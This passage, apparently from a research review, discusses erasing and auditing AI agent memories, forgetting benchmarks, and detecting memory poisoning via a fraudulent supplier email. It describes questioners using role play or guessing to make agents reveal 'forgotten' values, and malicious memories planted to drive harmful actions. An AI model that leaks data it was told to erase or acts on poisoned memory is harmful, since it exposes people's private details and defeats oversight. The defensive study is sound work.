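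It also makes the courier's and the cleaning firm's details in Tuesday's summary unreadable. In the experiment, forgetting a random 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it used four-message windows. If an agent forgets a share p of its messages, a memory with f source messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f, which is small when f is in the hundreds. The lost memories can be rewritten from the surviving messages. For whole-session summaries, this raised a score for the quality of the agent's answers from 13.8 to 27.9, compared with 27.8 before any forgetting.

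Key destruction therefore looks workable for agents that write memories from little text at a time. Its guarantee covers only copies inside the system, so Wednesday's answer in the colleague's mailbox would stay readable. The guarantee also depends on the software having access to everything in the prompt. Ameur and colleagues used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may copy secrets more or less often, though this shouldn't affect Linera's guarantee.

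Erasing what memories contain while keeping a readable list of which memory came from which only partly resolves the conflict between erasure and auditing. An investigator could still see that Tuesday's summary depended on Monday's email, but not what either contained. A fraudster might ask for an email to be erased to destroy the evidence. The company could refuse if it needed the email for a legal claim, but it would have to recognise the fraud first.

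Most memory systems are far from this standard. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave six of them 135 requests to forget something, phrased as a user would. No system fully met more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The test is strict, since a single wrong answer about the forgotten fact or about unrelated memories fails the whole request. But the separate scores were poor too. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 passed 8.5% of the direct questions about whether a fact was gone. LangMem passed 37.9%, but it also lost unrelated facts and answered only 20% of the questions about them correctly.

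Replacing a fact went better than removing one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But when the questioner used tricks such as role play or guessing, the systems revealed the old value in most cases. A company that replaces a fraudster's account number with the supplier's real one should therefore check both that the agent gives the right number and that the fraudster's number is gone.

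*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Deleting only the original record left as much of its information in the summaries as deleting nothing, but rewriting the summary, removing it or replacing it with a redaction notice each worked completely. The difficulty is finding every copy. A system that passed most of Xie and colleagues' requests, and did so for an agent with files, caches and outside services, would be a clear advance.

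### Auditing data that the auditor should not see

To trace the £4,200 payment, an outside auditor would open Tuesday's summary and find the courier's and the cleaning firm's bank details. The saved prompts contain even more. Replay exposes the data further, because each run sends parts of the memory to the model. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the suppliers' details thousands of times in a test with 10,020 runs.

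An auditor has to know a real applicant's home address to confirm that it has been deleted. Ameur and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the 71 secrets they searched for. Planted secrets like these test a deletion system in general, but they can't confirm that it handled one person's request.

A Merkle proof limits exposure to the record it covers, but it doesn't help the auditor decide which record to request. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tries to detect poisoning from the agent's tool calls alone, which would expose much less than reading its memory. However, the paper's full title describes the standalone detector as "falsified".

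Trusted hardware could let an auditor's program search the memory and return only its findings. The company would check the program in advance, and the auditor would use attestation to confirm that the same program had run. However, deployed systems don't yet extend this protection to vector stores. Computing on encrypted data wouldn't require this hardware, but even at the lowest overhead that Forough and colleagues report, the seven-day replay test would take almost two years.

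The findings can leak data. Even if the program answers only yes or no, an auditor could ask whether the courier's account number is above 50,000,000, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Because 2²⁷ is more than 100 million, 27 answers are enough to reveal all eight digits. The company therefore has to restrict which questions the program accepts and how many it answers. Strict limits protect the courier but may stop the auditor from following an unexpected lead.

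Researchers could measure this trade-off by planting false entries and unrelated secrets in the same memory, then reporting how many false entries an auditor found and how many secrets the auditor could have inferred. Finding 95% of the false entries while being unable to infer any of the secrets would be a strong result.

### Benchmarks that test one stage at a time

*From Agent Traces to Trust* finds that the groups of benchmarks it compares test separate parts of the problem, such as tool calls or memory, while tests of the whole chain of evidence remain underdeveloped. Memory systems commonly support writing and retrieving entries, but far fewer detect conflicting or outdated ones.

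Two other 2026 works share the name MemAudit with the method from Tan and colleagues, but neither measures whether an auditor can find the cause of a harmful action. *MEMAUDIT* (2026) scores what a system has written to memory before retrieval. This distinguishes a bad memory from a failed search or a model's failure to use good evidence, any of which could produce a wrong final answer. *MemAudit* (2026) tests whether an assistant's memory captures facts about invented users.

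Many of these tests also use a language model to mark the results. Xie and colleagues checked 100 of their model's decisions by hand and agreed with 98. In the benchmark with invented users, the marking model sees the predicted and correct answers side by side, and its creators warn that wording can affect the score. Yang and colleagues also use a model to decide whether stored text came from the attack. An error of a few percent matters little when systems fail 98% of requests, but it would matter a lot for a system reported to delete 99% of what it should.

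*MemSecBench* (2026) comes closest to testing a full investigation. It follows a malicious memory from when an agent saves it, through the harm it causes, to an attempt to remove it without damaging other memories. One scenario involves setting up a new supplier. Every combination of harness and model tested was vulnerable to attack. A similar benchmark could also test an auditor by hiding second copies of the false entry in a file and a message, limiting the number of replays, and requiring the auditor to identify the email the entry came from.
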